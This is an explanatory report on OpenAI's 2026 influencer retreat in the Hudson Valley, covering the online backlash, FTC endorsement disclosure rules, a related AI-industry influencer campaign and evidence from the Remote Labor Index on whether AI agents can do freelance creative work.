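# The OpenAI influencer retreat of summer 2026 and the criticism of those who attended

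## What happened at the retreat and in the days after it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a group of influencers to Wildflower Farms, a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley, and spent two days showing them its products. The guests posted videos and photographs of the retreat on TikTok, Instagram, X and LinkedIn. Within days, followers, strangers and other influencers were attacking them for going. Most of the criticism was about AI's environmental impact, the luxury of the setting and the suspicion that the guests had sold out, though some critics also brought up jobs. The guests who responded said that they had gone to learn about a technology that is changing how people live, and that their critics were inconsistent.

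Marketers call this kind of outing a brand trip. A company arranges travel for influencers in the hope, or on the condition, that they will post about it. A Time article about an earlier trip run by the clothing company Shein gave the usual terms as free airfare, accommodation and products in exchange for posts. Beauty and fashion companies have run such trips for years, and AI companies have recently started to do the same. Microsoft took influencers to the Super Bowl in February 2026 to promote Copilot, its AI assistant, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reportedly gave a dinner for some, according to Sunil's *OpenAI faces backlash after hosting influencers at luxury ‘Summer Club’ retreat* (2026). Charles Porch joined OpenAI that February as its first vice-president of global creative partnerships, after 15 years at Facebook, Instagram and Meta, according to Cripps's *OpenAI's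 Influencer Retreat Flop Is a Warning for AI Brands*.

OpenAI held the retreat partly to introduce its guests to ChatGPT Work, a newly launched product that helps people draft documents, presentations and other material for their jobs. The company hoped the guests would then demonstrate the product to their audiences.

### The dates and the name

Posts by two guests suggest that the retreat began before Saturday 1 August, although most accounts say it took place "over the weekend". Marisa Chentakul, who posts as @meshtimes, posted a selfie and other pictures from the trip on X on Friday, according to SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*, the fullest of the news reports. Grace McCarrick, who gives advice on human resources and soft skills at work, wrote on LinkedIn on Monday morning that she had gone "last week". The technology news site TechCrunch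 quoted her post in a story of 3 August, so the Monday is 3 August and the Friday is 31 July.

No outlet gave the dates of arrival and departure. Megan Lieu, another guest, announced a "two-day brand trip", and a commenter on her video joked about a two-night stay. If Chentakul posted midway through the visit or at its end, the guests probably arrived on Wednesday or Thursday. The retreat fell mainly on the weekend only if she posted on the day she arrived. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, may explain the confusion, because it has the influencers publishing their videos over the weekend without specifying when they filmed them.

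The event also has two names. Quartz wrote that the company called it "Summer Club", and TechCrunch used that name too. Business Insider and several others used "Summer Camp". The second name may have come from the guests, or they may have helped spread it. Chentakul captioned her pictures "adult summer camp in upstate new york with oai", and an Instagram user who posts as @nat.lucyy wrote that she "got to go to summer camp" with OpenAI. Both names refer to the same two-day retreat, the only one on record for that week.

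### The programme

Wildflower Farms covers 140 acres, and the guests slept in private cabins. They ate food from local farms and drank wine at a long wooden table that seated about thirty. Bistro lights hung over it, and OpenAI's logo glowed at the far end. The retreat included classes on OpenAI's newest tools, a painting workshop and a session with a beekeeper. Some of the influencers posted about websites they had built with ChatGPT. OpenAI gave its guests canvas bags and jars of honey with its branding.

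It is harder to say how the two days were divided between software and leisure, because Business Insider pieced the programme together from the guests' posts. Cripps, who writes for a marketing trade site, noted that TechCrunch and NBC News both described posts full of cabins, nature excursions and meals, with little about the product, and concluded that the content did not match OpenAI's description of an educational event. That is a fair comment on the publicity but weaker evidence about the timetable, since an outdoor dinner makes a better video than a class on drafting presentations, and guests could have attended hours of classes without filming them. McCarrick's recap video has a little about both leisure and learning. She praised the activities and the seating as "thoughtful" and described the other guests as rather nerdy people who like to learn.

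### The guests

OpenAI would not tell SAN how many influencers it had invited or how many had turned it down. SAN identified five who went, along with their followings at the time:

| Guest | Subject | TikTok followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justyn Berkovits (@justyn.ai) | AI tools | 171,000 | 154,000 |
| @softgirlnocode | AI | 29,500 | 179,000 |
| @careercolin | Career education | 125,000 | 235,000 |
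| Megan Lieu | Data science and technology | 11,000 | 227,000 |
| Grace McCarrick | Human-resources advice | 146,000 | 93,100 |

Chentakul and @nat.lucyy bring the number of named guests to seven. The table for thirty gives a rough idea of the group's size, though OpenAI staff presumably sat at it too.

SAN judged that OpenAI had mainly invited people who already embrace AI, along with people who give career advice, and the named guests fit that description. Their followers come to them for help with office work, job interviews or software. Lieu, for instance, teaches people to use ChatGPT to write LinkedIn posts that do not sound machine-written. As far as the reports describe them, none of the named guests posts mainly about illustration, fiction, film or music, the fields where the dispute over AI and creative work has been most bitter. This evidence suggests that OpenAI was giving people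 who already liked its products something to post about, rather than trying to win over hostile artists.

McCarrick wrote that more men than women attended and that the women were taking most of the abuse, but Cripps wrote that most of the guests were women. Neither published a count, and nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question without a guest list.

### What it cost

Several figures for the cost of the retreat circulated in the first week. They measure different things, though people quoted them as competing estimates of the same cost. The first comes from a Business Insider report, which The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* quoted in English. The last comes from Andrew Yeung, a commentator on the influencer business; *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) cited him.

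| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2,000 a night | Business Insider | The resort's price for a room, especially at weekends |
| About $2,250 to $5,400 a night | Cripps | The range of prices for cabins at the resort |
| $5,000 a night | A critic who spoke to TechCrunch | Her description of a guest's suite, in the course of a complaint |
| $10,000 a head | Andrew Yeung | His estimate of the cost of the retreat for each guest |

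OpenAI is not known to have paid any of these sums. The critic's $5,000 is near the top of the range that Cripps gave, so some cabins do cost about that much, but there is no evidence that any particular influencer slept in one. Yeung's estimate is possible. At the advertised prices, a member of the public would have paid between about $4,500 and $10,800 for two nights in a cabin, before food, classes, gifts and travel. However, a company that books many cabins at once may well get a discount, and Sataua did not report how Yeung arrived at his number.

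### From Friday to Monday

The criticism was loud by Sunday 2 August, when Meredith Lynch, an influencer who covers politics and pop culture, published a video calling the guests' participation "deeply disgusting and embarrassing", according to Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI's first-ever influencer brand trip sparks backlash*. The video was one of a series, and other influencers made videos of their own. Charlee Remitz said she found it immoral to accept such a trip when people like her had spent June working unpaid for restrictions on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems.

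On Monday morning McCarrick defended herself on LinkedIn, writing that she "didn't for one second consider it could be controversial". TechCrunch published its story the same day, and Business Insider published its own by that evening in New York. The journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote on X that the internet was cancelling the guests. For the rest of the week, most of the coverage came from the business and marketing press, which sharply criticised OpenAI's judgement.

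Some guests responded to the criticism by deleting posts. Chentakul's pictures were still on X on Monday morning, but she had deleted them by the afternoon. The replies had included sarcastic congratulations on a summer camp hosted by a corporation that harms wildlife. She did not immediately respond to SAN's request for comment. Another guest first relabelled the trip as time with "a tech company" and then deleted the video about OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI flew influencers to a nature resort to fix its image*. Quartz described an influencer who appeared to have deleted a video but kept other posts that did not mention the company. This may well be the same person. Cripps wrote that a few guests had deleted posts or turned off comments, but did not name them.

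The comments under Berkovits's post were mostly positive when SAN looked on Monday afternoon, but one commenter accused him of deleting hostile ones. SAN did not establish whether he had, so the remaining comments may not reflect the overall reaction. McCarrick kept her posts up and promised to share more about what she had learned.

### What the critics objected to

Axios' *The AI perception bubble*, published on 13 August 2026, grouped the criticism under environmental impact, job losses to automation and corporate power. The quoted comments fit a somewhat different grouping.

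The most common complaints were about the environment. Critics asked how a company whose data centres use a lot of electricity and water could entertain people at a resort devoted to nature. X users joked that OpenAI was "sending them to nature before they turn it into a data center". One person asked a guest whether she would film herself getting ready for a tour of a data centre. Others accused the company of greenwashing, or making itself look kinder to the environment than it is. The timing made this worse, because the press was reporting that OpenAI was close to a $500 billion deal for a data centre in Ohio.

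A second group of critics objected to the luxury. The woman who mentioned the suite told TechCrunch that many Americans already view AI negatively, and that "posh influencers' events" give them more reason to. She wanted a broader conversation about using the technology responsibly. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and has no problem with it could make the same complaint.

Another criticism, aimed more at the guests than at OpenAI, was that they had sold out. The top comment under Lieu's video read "I sold my soul for a 2 night stay cabin, guys". A commenter accused McCarrick of selling her morals, and Lynch said the guests were "all cashing their Sam Altman checks", a reference to OpenAI's chief executive, at the expense of communities beside data centres. *OpenAI Sent Creators to a Lux Outdoor Retreat*, an opinion piece in the advertising publication Muse by Clios, argued more carefully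 that many of the guests had built their followings on being intelligent and credible, so they were lending OpenAI their credibility, whereas a beauty influencer lends only a face. That argument depends on followers having expected the guests to be independent, and an account that exists to recommend AI tools has less independence to lose than one that gives career advice.

Some commenters criticized OpenAI's power and its choice of customers. Quartz reported that critical comments mentioned the company's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. McCarrick said people had shouted at her about "fascism" as well as water and wildlife.

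Jobs come last in this sorting of the objections, although IBTimes UK put them first. On 5 August its *Influencers Criticised for Attending OpenAI Luxury Retreat Amid AI Job Threat Concerns* (2026) presented the affair as a debate between critics who feared that AI would threaten creative jobs and guests who saw a chance to learn about its future role in content creation. The Verge, as quoted by The Week, also included potential job losses among the concerns that commenters raised, after the environment and the building of data centres. But none of the comments quoted by SAN, Quartz, Sataua or The Next Web is about jobs. The threat to jobs may still be the most serious objection, even though most of the quoted critics did not raise it that weekend.

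CARMA, a media analysis company, ranked the criticisms for Marketing-Interactive. It found that OpenAI's use of influencers for marketing drew the most criticism, ahead of general disappointment about AI and ethical worries about the technology. But the categories overlap heavily. For example, someone who mocks a beekeeping class run by a company that builds data centres is objecting to both the marketing and the environmental damage, so the comment could fit more than one category.

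### OpenAI's account

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the retreat was education-led and meant to give influencers direct experience of the company's tools, as part of a broader effort to help people understand practical uses of ChatGPT. The company also said that working with influencers in this way was standard practice across the technology industry. Responding to the criticism, Pusateri said that OpenAI welcomed "healthy debate" and valued influencers who attend its events and "ask tough questions". OpenAI gave much the same prepared statement to Fast Company, USA Today and SAN.

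Pusateri said OpenAI would go on valuing influencers "just as we do traditional media and other marketing partners". The word "other" suggests that OpenAI counts influencers as marketing partners, which a reporter attending a product demonstration normally is not. This is hard to square with the description of the retreat as a class that some interested people attended to learn, although a company can teach people and use them for publicity in the same two days.

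Business Insider asked OpenAI whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or lodging, or required them to post. OpenAI did not answer, and neither did several of the influencers Business Insider approached. Berkovits wrote that ChatGPT "flew me out" for its first brand trip, which implies that OpenAI bought at least his ticket. Nobody has reported that any guest paid for a cabin.

It is unclear whether OpenAI paid attendees a fee, and reports conflict. Muse by Clios called the guests "seemingly unpaid", while SAN wrote of a "paid brand trip" and Lynch spoke of checks. None of them produced a contract, an invoice or an admission. At least one guest's account supports the claim that travel was free, but none supports the claim of a fee.

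OpenAI still seems interested in working with influencers. Cripps mentioned reports of a second Summer Club, on the West Coast, which OpenAI had not confirmed. On 23 September, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reported that the company was increasing its use of influencers to promote the chatbot.

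## Brand trips as paid endorsement, and what must be disclosed

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI paid the influencers a fee. Under US advertising rules, influencers should tell their audience about a free cabin at a luxury resort even if they received no fee, because regulators see the trip itself as a form of advertising.

### What the company gives and what it gets

For a brand trip, a company looks for guests whose followers resemble the customers it wants. OpenAI was selling an office product, and it invited people who post about business, job interviews and technology to "test and promote" it, in SAN's words. This fit can matter more than how many followers a guest has, because a data scientist's followers are more likely than the average viewer of a television commercial to want help with office software.

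The company gives guests something to film as well as free travel, lodging and gifts. Influencers have to post constantly, and a resort with beehives provides enough material for several days.

The terms of such trips rarely become public, but Passionfruit's *The Cost of a Free Trip*, an essay in a newsletter about the influencer business, sets out one deal in full. The writer, who usually posts about politics, received economy flights and ten days of five-star accommodation from a travel company. In return, the writer had to publish a few Instagram stories a day and two posts that would stay up for a year. The stories, which normally vanish after a day, had to remain on the writer's profile in a saved collection. The company could reuse all of this content in its own marketing, and the writer also had to give an interview after the trip.

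The writer concluded that there was no catch, despite worrying beforehand about having to promote the trip even if it disappointed. That obligation is a catch for the audience, if not for the writer. OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of its retreat, so its guests may have had far more freedom, including to post nothing.

Even without a contract, a guest has reasons to speak well of the company. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, say that people who review free products may believe the gifts will stop if they write something negative, even if the company has assured them otherwise. An influencer who hopes to be invited to the next retreat is in the same position.

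A trip can also be cheap compared with buying posts one at a time. A commentator quoted by Fox News put the cost of a trip run by the cosmetics company Tarte at about $200,000, and the price of a single TikTok video by one of the guests at $70,000 to $100,000. At those prices, one video from each of ten guests would have cost at least $700,000.

OpenAI's guests had modest followings and presumably charge much less. A marketing agency working on a different AI campaign in 2026 offered influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video. If Andrew Yeung's estimate of $10,000 a head for the retreat is right, OpenAI could have bought two such videos for what it spent on each guest. A guest who posts on several platforms over two days can easily publish more than that. Both figures are rough, but a company might prefer a retreat because it gets more posts for the same money.

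### Why a familiar person persuades

People discount an advertiser's praise for its own product because they expect it, and they discount a friend's recommendation much less. An influencer falls somewhere between the two. A follower who has watched someone talk about job interviews every morning for two years may feel they know that person well, even though the influencer has never heard of them. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship. FTC staff make a similar assumption when they write that followers are more likely to trust and rely on the people they follow.

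Disclosure is supposed to let followers take a free resort stay into account when they judge an influencer's praise. Without that knowledge, they will treat the praise as an ordinary customer's opinion. Experiments suggest that people do adjust their judgment, provided they notice the disclosure and understand it.

In *Disclosing Instagram Influencer Advertising* (2017), Evans, Phua, Lim and colleagues showed 237 students an influencer's post promoting a product. Each student saw the post labelled "Paid Ad", "Sponsored" or "SP", or with no disclosure. "Paid Ad" made students more likely to recognise the post as advertising. Students who recognised the advertising and remembered the disclosure had a lower opinion of the brand and were less inclined to share the post.

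Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, ran an online experiment in which about 400 people saw a Facebook post from either a celebrity or the brand itself, with or without a label saying that it was sponsored. The label made a difference only when the celebrity posted, presumably because people already know that a brand's own posts are advertising. People who recognised the celebrity's post as advertising trusted it less and were then less willing to share it.

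Both experiments measured what people thought and intended after seeing a single post, and neither involved an AI product or a luxury trip. They can't show how many people subscribed to ChatGPT because of the retreat, or how many would have with different captions. But they do support the modest conclusions that the wording of a disclosure matters and that a clear one somewhat reduces goodwill toward the sponsor. This gives companies and influencers a reason to prefer vague labels. Guests who plainly called the retreat a brand trip may also have drawn more hostility than they would have with a vaguer caption.

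### Whether the retreat was "education-led"

OpenAI described the retreat as education-led and as standard practice in the technology industry. Companies also invite reporters to events, run training courses and buy advertisements, and a brand trip has elements of all three.

| Format | Who takes part | What the company provides | What the company hopes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press trip | Reporters who cover the company | Access, and often hospitality | Coverage, over which it has no control |
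| Training course | People who need the skill | Teaching | Competent users, who may become customers |
| Paid advertisement | Anyone the company hires | A fee and an approved message | Its own message in front of an audience |
| Brand trip | People with a following | Travel, lodging, gifts and sometimes a fee | Favourable posts in the guests' own voices |

Hospitality alone doesn't distinguish a brand trip from a press event. OpenAI once hosted ten reporters for dinner at a Mediterranean restaurant in San Francisco, where Sam Altman and other executives took questions on the record. The reporter from Platformer, a technology newsletter, normally pays his own expenses at such events under his ethics policy. Paying for his share of the dinner would have been awkward, so he gave $200 to the Committee to Protect Journalists and told his readers.

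That reporter was there to question the executives and had a published rule about accepting gifts. Influencers can work to the same standard, and OpenAI said it valued tough questions from them. But if a guest did ask the company a hard question, the answer has not featured in coverage of the retreat.

Comparing the retreat to a training course is more favourable to OpenAI, because the retreat included classes. But OpenAI already runs training on a much larger scale. OpenAI (2025) described business owners working with its technical staff and volunteers on planning, marketing and design at its Small Business Jam, a set of events at five sites. An earlier version for charities brought together nearly 1,000 leaders at ten sites. Both were part of OpenAI Academy, a free online programme that had reached 2.5 million people by the company's count.

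The people at those events needed the skill for their own work, whereas OpenAI chose the guests at Wildflower Farms at least partly for their audiences. Sataua reported a related criticism from Yeung, that the company should have spent the money on an event that gave the wider public access to AI education. A defender could reasonably reply that teaching thirty people with large followings is an efficient way to teach the public, which is close to OpenAI's own argument. That reply still defends the retreat as a form of promotion, because it relies on the guests to reach the public.

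The retreat was a brand trip with classes, and some guests called it a brand trip themselves. "Education-led" may well describe the timetable accurately, but it leaves out the purpose.

### AI companies and influencers in 2026

OpenAI had been preparing to work more closely with well-known people for months before the retreat. When it hired Charles Porch from Instagram in February, FutureParty's *OpenAI Hires Charles Porch To Head Creative Partnerships* described his task as winning creative workers over to AI. This was difficult because OpenAI had angered rights holders by training on copyrighted material and by the way it launched Sora, its video generator, although it had also signed a large deal to license some Disney characters.

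The retreat looks like a different project from the one FutureParty described, since none of the named guests posts mainly about the arts. No report has established that Porch planned the event. Quartz presented his hiring and the retreat as part of the same marketing push, and noted that OpenAI was also expanding its advertising business. The company had opened its self-service advertising system to all US businesses after dropping a $50,000 minimum that had kept smaller ones out.

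Anthropic's dinner for influencers and Microsoft's Super Bowl outing support OpenAI's remark that such events are standard practice, at least for 2026. They are less useful for judging whether the practice is good, because a one-evening dinner and a football game that isn't presented as a lesson don't raise quite the same questions as two days of classes at a resort.

Quartz did not report any fees for either event. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI pays some influencers to promote ChatGPT, but this does not show that the guests at the retreat were paid.

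### The US rule on endorsements

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (16 CFR Part 255, 2023) explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to endorsements. The FTC defines an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. Demonstrations and tags in social media posts can count, and the subject can be a product, brand, company or industry. A post that praises OpenAI as a host could therefore qualify even if it never mentions ChatGPT Work.

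A material connection is a tie to the seller that might affect how much weight the audience gives an endorsement. An endorser must disclose it when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it. Money is one example. Free products, even those unrelated to the product endorsed, and early access to something new also count "regardless of whether the advertiser requires an endorsement in return".

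FTC staff have addressed a case much like the retreat. A blogger asks about a company that will fly her to a product launch and put her up in a hotel for a couple of nights, without paying her. The staff say she should disclose the free travel and accommodation if she writes about the product. The unanswered question about fees therefore affects what a guest should disclose, but not whether a guest who travelled free should disclose anything. A guest who also received a fee would have to disclose that too, because mentioning only the free trip would imply that there was nothing else.

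The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. It should take the same form as the endorsement, so a video that makes an endorsement both visually and aloud should disclose it both on screen and aloud. On social media the disclosure should also be unavoidable, which rules out a note on the influencer's profile page or one that readers see only after clicking "more". A platform's built-in label can also be inadequate, for instance when it appears in small white letters on a pale background for five seconds.

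Endorsers must give honest opinions as well as make disclosures. The FTC gives the example of a disc jockey who talks on the radio about enjoying a particular coffee maker every morning. If the disc jockey has used it only at the manufacturer's demonstration, the advertisement is deceptive. Similarly, an influencer who first opened ChatGPT Work in a class at the resort could truthfully describe that class, but could not yet claim to use the product daily.

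An influencer may be liable for failing to disclose a connection or for making claims they know, or should know, are deceptive. The company may be liable for the same post, sometimes even when the influencer is not. It should tell influencers what to disclose, monitor what they publish and act on any problems it finds. The FTC gives the example of a toolmaker that sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention. The toolmaker should bring up disclosure when it provides the lathe. Advertising and public relations agencies may also be liable if they hire and direct influencers who leave out the necessary disclosures.

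The Guides do not have the force of law, so to act on a breach the FTC has to show that a post was deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. FTC staff write that they usually focus on advertisers and their agencies, but that a case against an individual might be appropriate if, for example, the person ignored warnings. A typical guest at the retreat would therefore have had little reason to fear an FTC case. OpenAI had more reason to give its guests clear instructions, but there is no public record of whether it did.

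FTC staff reject the argument that disclosure is unnecessary because audiences already know influencers are paid. Some influencers are paid for what they mention and others simply like it, and viewers can't always tell which. The same argument could reasonably be made about the retreat, since the company's logo was on display and the commenters who mocked the guests for selling out clearly understood the arrangement. But those commenters are a poor sample of the audience, because a viewer who scrolls past a pretty cabin and thinks slightly better of ChatGPT leaves no comment.

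### The rule applied to three invented captions

The captions below are invented for a hypothetical guest who received free travel, two nights in a cabin and some gifts from OpenAI, but no fee.

> Two days in the woods with @openai 🐝 Painted badly, ate well, and found a much faster way to write my weekly report. Thank you for having me!

This post is an endorsement, since it tags the company and praises what its product can do, but it probably doesn't disclose enough. FTC staff say that tagging a brand does not reveal a connection, because people also tag things they merely like. They say a bare "thank you" doesn't reveal one either, because it might be gratitude for a good product. A reader could guess from "having me" that the writer was a guest, but would not learn that OpenAI had paid for the flight and the room. Adding "#hosted" would not help much, because staff consider that word unclear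 too.

> OpenAI flew me to a resort in the Hudson Valley and paid for my cabin so I could try ChatGPT Work. It turned my notes into a decent slide deck on the first try.

This wording is good because it names the company, describes the gift and comes at the start, where Instagram will show it without a click. It closely follows an example the staff approve, in which a brand flew someone to Hawaii for a launch. The second sentence also describes only what the writer experienced. The main risk is placement. If the praise is in a video, a disclosure in the caption alone may not be enough, and staff think a disclosure in TikTok's small text description is very unlikely to be clear and conspicuous. The guest should put the same words on the screen, and say them aloud if she praises the product aloud.

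> Week three of planning my Mondays with ChatGPT Work and I'm not going back. #partner

Every post needs its own disclosure, because new viewers will not have seen the earlier ones. A guest's connection to the sponsor does matter less over time. Staff think that a free $60 video game probably stops mattering after a year, though a free $50,000 car would not. A stay worth several thousand dollars is likely to still matter after three weeks. "#partner" is not enough, since staff call the word ambiguous and confusing. The mistake is easy to make. The Passionfruit writer used the same hashtag and believed that it met the standard, although those posts also thanked the sponsor. "#ad" would be simpler, and staff accept it for free gifts as well as for payments.

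A guest does not need to label a post that promotes nothing, such as a close-up of a bee with no tag and no mention of OpenAI or the resort. The captions quoted in news reports are not enough to show that any guest broke the rule, because judging a post requires seeing all of it, including the speech, the on-screen text and any label the platform added.

### Build American AI and its connection to OpenAI

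Before the retreat, another campaign had made people suspicious of influencers who praise AI. In spring 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to say that China's progress in AI was a threat. The client was a nonprofit, Build American AI. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited her to take part, and several other influencers confirmed the details.

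*OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quoted her report at length. The sample script for influencers began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and warned that China might take American jobs and the personal data of the speaker's children. The campaign first sought women who post about family and lifestyle to left-leaning audiences, and later wanted male lifestyle influencers and political commentators too. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* gave a similar account, also based on WIRED.

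Lorenz described two influencers who posted in favour of American AI, neither of them among the named guests at the retreat. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not reveal who was paying, so critics' usual description of this campaign as undisclosed needs some qualification. FTC staff advise that an influencer should probably identify the sponsor when its identity is unclear and would matter to consumers. It matters a good deal here, because a mother who mentions that AI keeps her organised and adds that America should lead in it sounds quite different once the viewer knows that a political group paid for the advertisement.

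The FTC may not be able to act on such posts, because it has no jurisdiction over political advertisements. Its Guides do cover endorsements of an industry, so they might cover a post about the usefulness of AI, but a post about beating China looks more like politics. The law is much clearer for a guest who praises ChatGPT Work, because OpenAI sells that product.

The retreat was also far more open about its sponsor than the Build American AI videos, whose viewers could know they were watching an advertisement without knowing whose it was. Viewers of the retreat videos knew that OpenAI was the host, but not what the guests had received.

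The evidence indicates that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, helped fund the network behind the campaign. This is a narrower claim than the Tech Oversight Project's headline, which called the network "OpenAI-funded". Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC launched in August 2025 as a $100 million effort to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Its main backers included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

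In a June 2026 statement, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had supported the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that the company does not direct the super PAC or have any view into its operations, and that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI. It also urged groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

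This is the company's own account, but the press release that blamed OpenAI contained no evidence of a corporate donation. It is also unclear whether any of the Brockmans' money paid for the influencers, because they gave to the super PAC, while its nonprofit arm ran the campaign. Critics call the nonprofit a "dark money" group because it does not have to name its donors. The documented connection is that OpenAI's president was one of the super PAC's largest donors. It would be wrong to say that OpenAI ran the campaign, but the public can hardly be expected to treat its president's politics as entirely separate from the company.

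OpenAI's own employees had trouble separating the company from Leading the Future. In July WIRED reported that some of them had given more than $200,000 to a super PAC set up to counter it. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relayed a New York Times report that Brockman would not give the second half of the $50 million that he and his wife had promised. He had written to staff in June that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC reflected on the company, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal messages and credited the decision to pressure from staff. Brockman's wording leaves him free to give again, and the super PAC keeps the $25 million already donated.

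Influencer campaigns about AI continued into the autumn. On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described at least two dozen campaigns that appeared to run through Urban Legend, a marketing firm. It traced shortened links in X posts through an address the firm seems to use to count clicks, and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share them. Most of the posts had no sign of sponsorship. One had an advertisement label and named Build American AI.

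Tracking links are good evidence that someone was counting clicks, but weaker evidence of who was paying, because Urban Legend works for many clients and declined to comment. OpenAI is unlikely to have paid for much of the campaigning, since one of the most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic are too "woke".

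## Whether AI threatens creative jobs

Although jobs hardly featured in the comments that reporters quoted, the threat to creative work is the objection with the most research behind it. In IBTimes UK's version, the influencers were celebrating technology that could eventually replace people in creative careers. The argument depends on three claims:

1. AI can do much of what clients pay creative workers to do.
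2. Clients will use it to replace those workers rather than to commission more from them.
3. Influencers are among the people it can replace.

If only the first claim is true, AI is a powerful tool and creative workers may benefit from it. If the first two are true and the third is false, the guests at Wildflower Farms were promoting something that harms other people's livelihoods but not their own, which makes them no less open to criticism.

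AI companies did a lot to spread this argument themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, suggested that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations but also feed the public backlash. By April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was complaining that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible". So a critic who told a guest that OpenAI wants to automate everyone's job was repeating, with some exaggeration, what the industry's leaders had said. There is better evidence about AI's effect on jobs than their forecasts, which are poor evidence.

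### Whether AI can do the work

The most direct test is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They also got permission to use some projects found elsewhere online. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, or Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

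Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished piece. The researchers also recorded how long the professional took and what the work cost. The final set has 240 projects, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, which raised the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

An AI agent (a model that can operate software and work through many steps on its own) receives the brief and the files and has to hand in a finished piece. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's piece as the commissioned work. The main score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional.

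| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In the first round, the agents often failed in ways any client would notice. One delivered an eight-second video when the brief specified eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings made of basic shapes, or views of a house that didn't match one another. Evaluators marked about 46% of the deliverables as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, and some were marked as both.

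The July figure comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard, so it was the best published score when OpenAI's guests arrived at the resort. Three months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave the new model's score as 41.3%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It was correct to tell the critics in August that AI could do less than a sixth of this work, but that estimate was badly out of date by November.

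Better equipment explains part of the rise. The original test allowed agents to spend $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that researchers raised the limit for the 2026 tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. The scores therefore don't show how much of the rise came from better models. This hardly matters to a freelancer worried about losing clients, because the clients can buy the same equipment.

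#### The creative projects in the index

Much of the index is creative work, including graphic design, video and animation, audio production, 3D modelling, game development and architecture. In 2025, when AI agents were failing at nearly everything, Mazeika and colleagues found that most of the agents' first successes were creative, especially in sound and images. The agents matched or beat professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the backing track, adding intro and outro music to voice-overs, and designing some logos and advertisements.

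By mid-2026 the agents were coming close on harder projects but not finishing them properly. One brief asked for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to the client's voice-over. The newer models' animation was smoother and better synchronized with the audio. Another brief asked for a redesign of an engagement ring, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would have accepted the advertisement, the ring, or the model's floor plan and bathroom design as finished work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block.

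Long projects were no harder for AI than short ones. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a trained musician does quickly. Creative workers therefore can't judge the risk from how long a job takes or how much training it requires.

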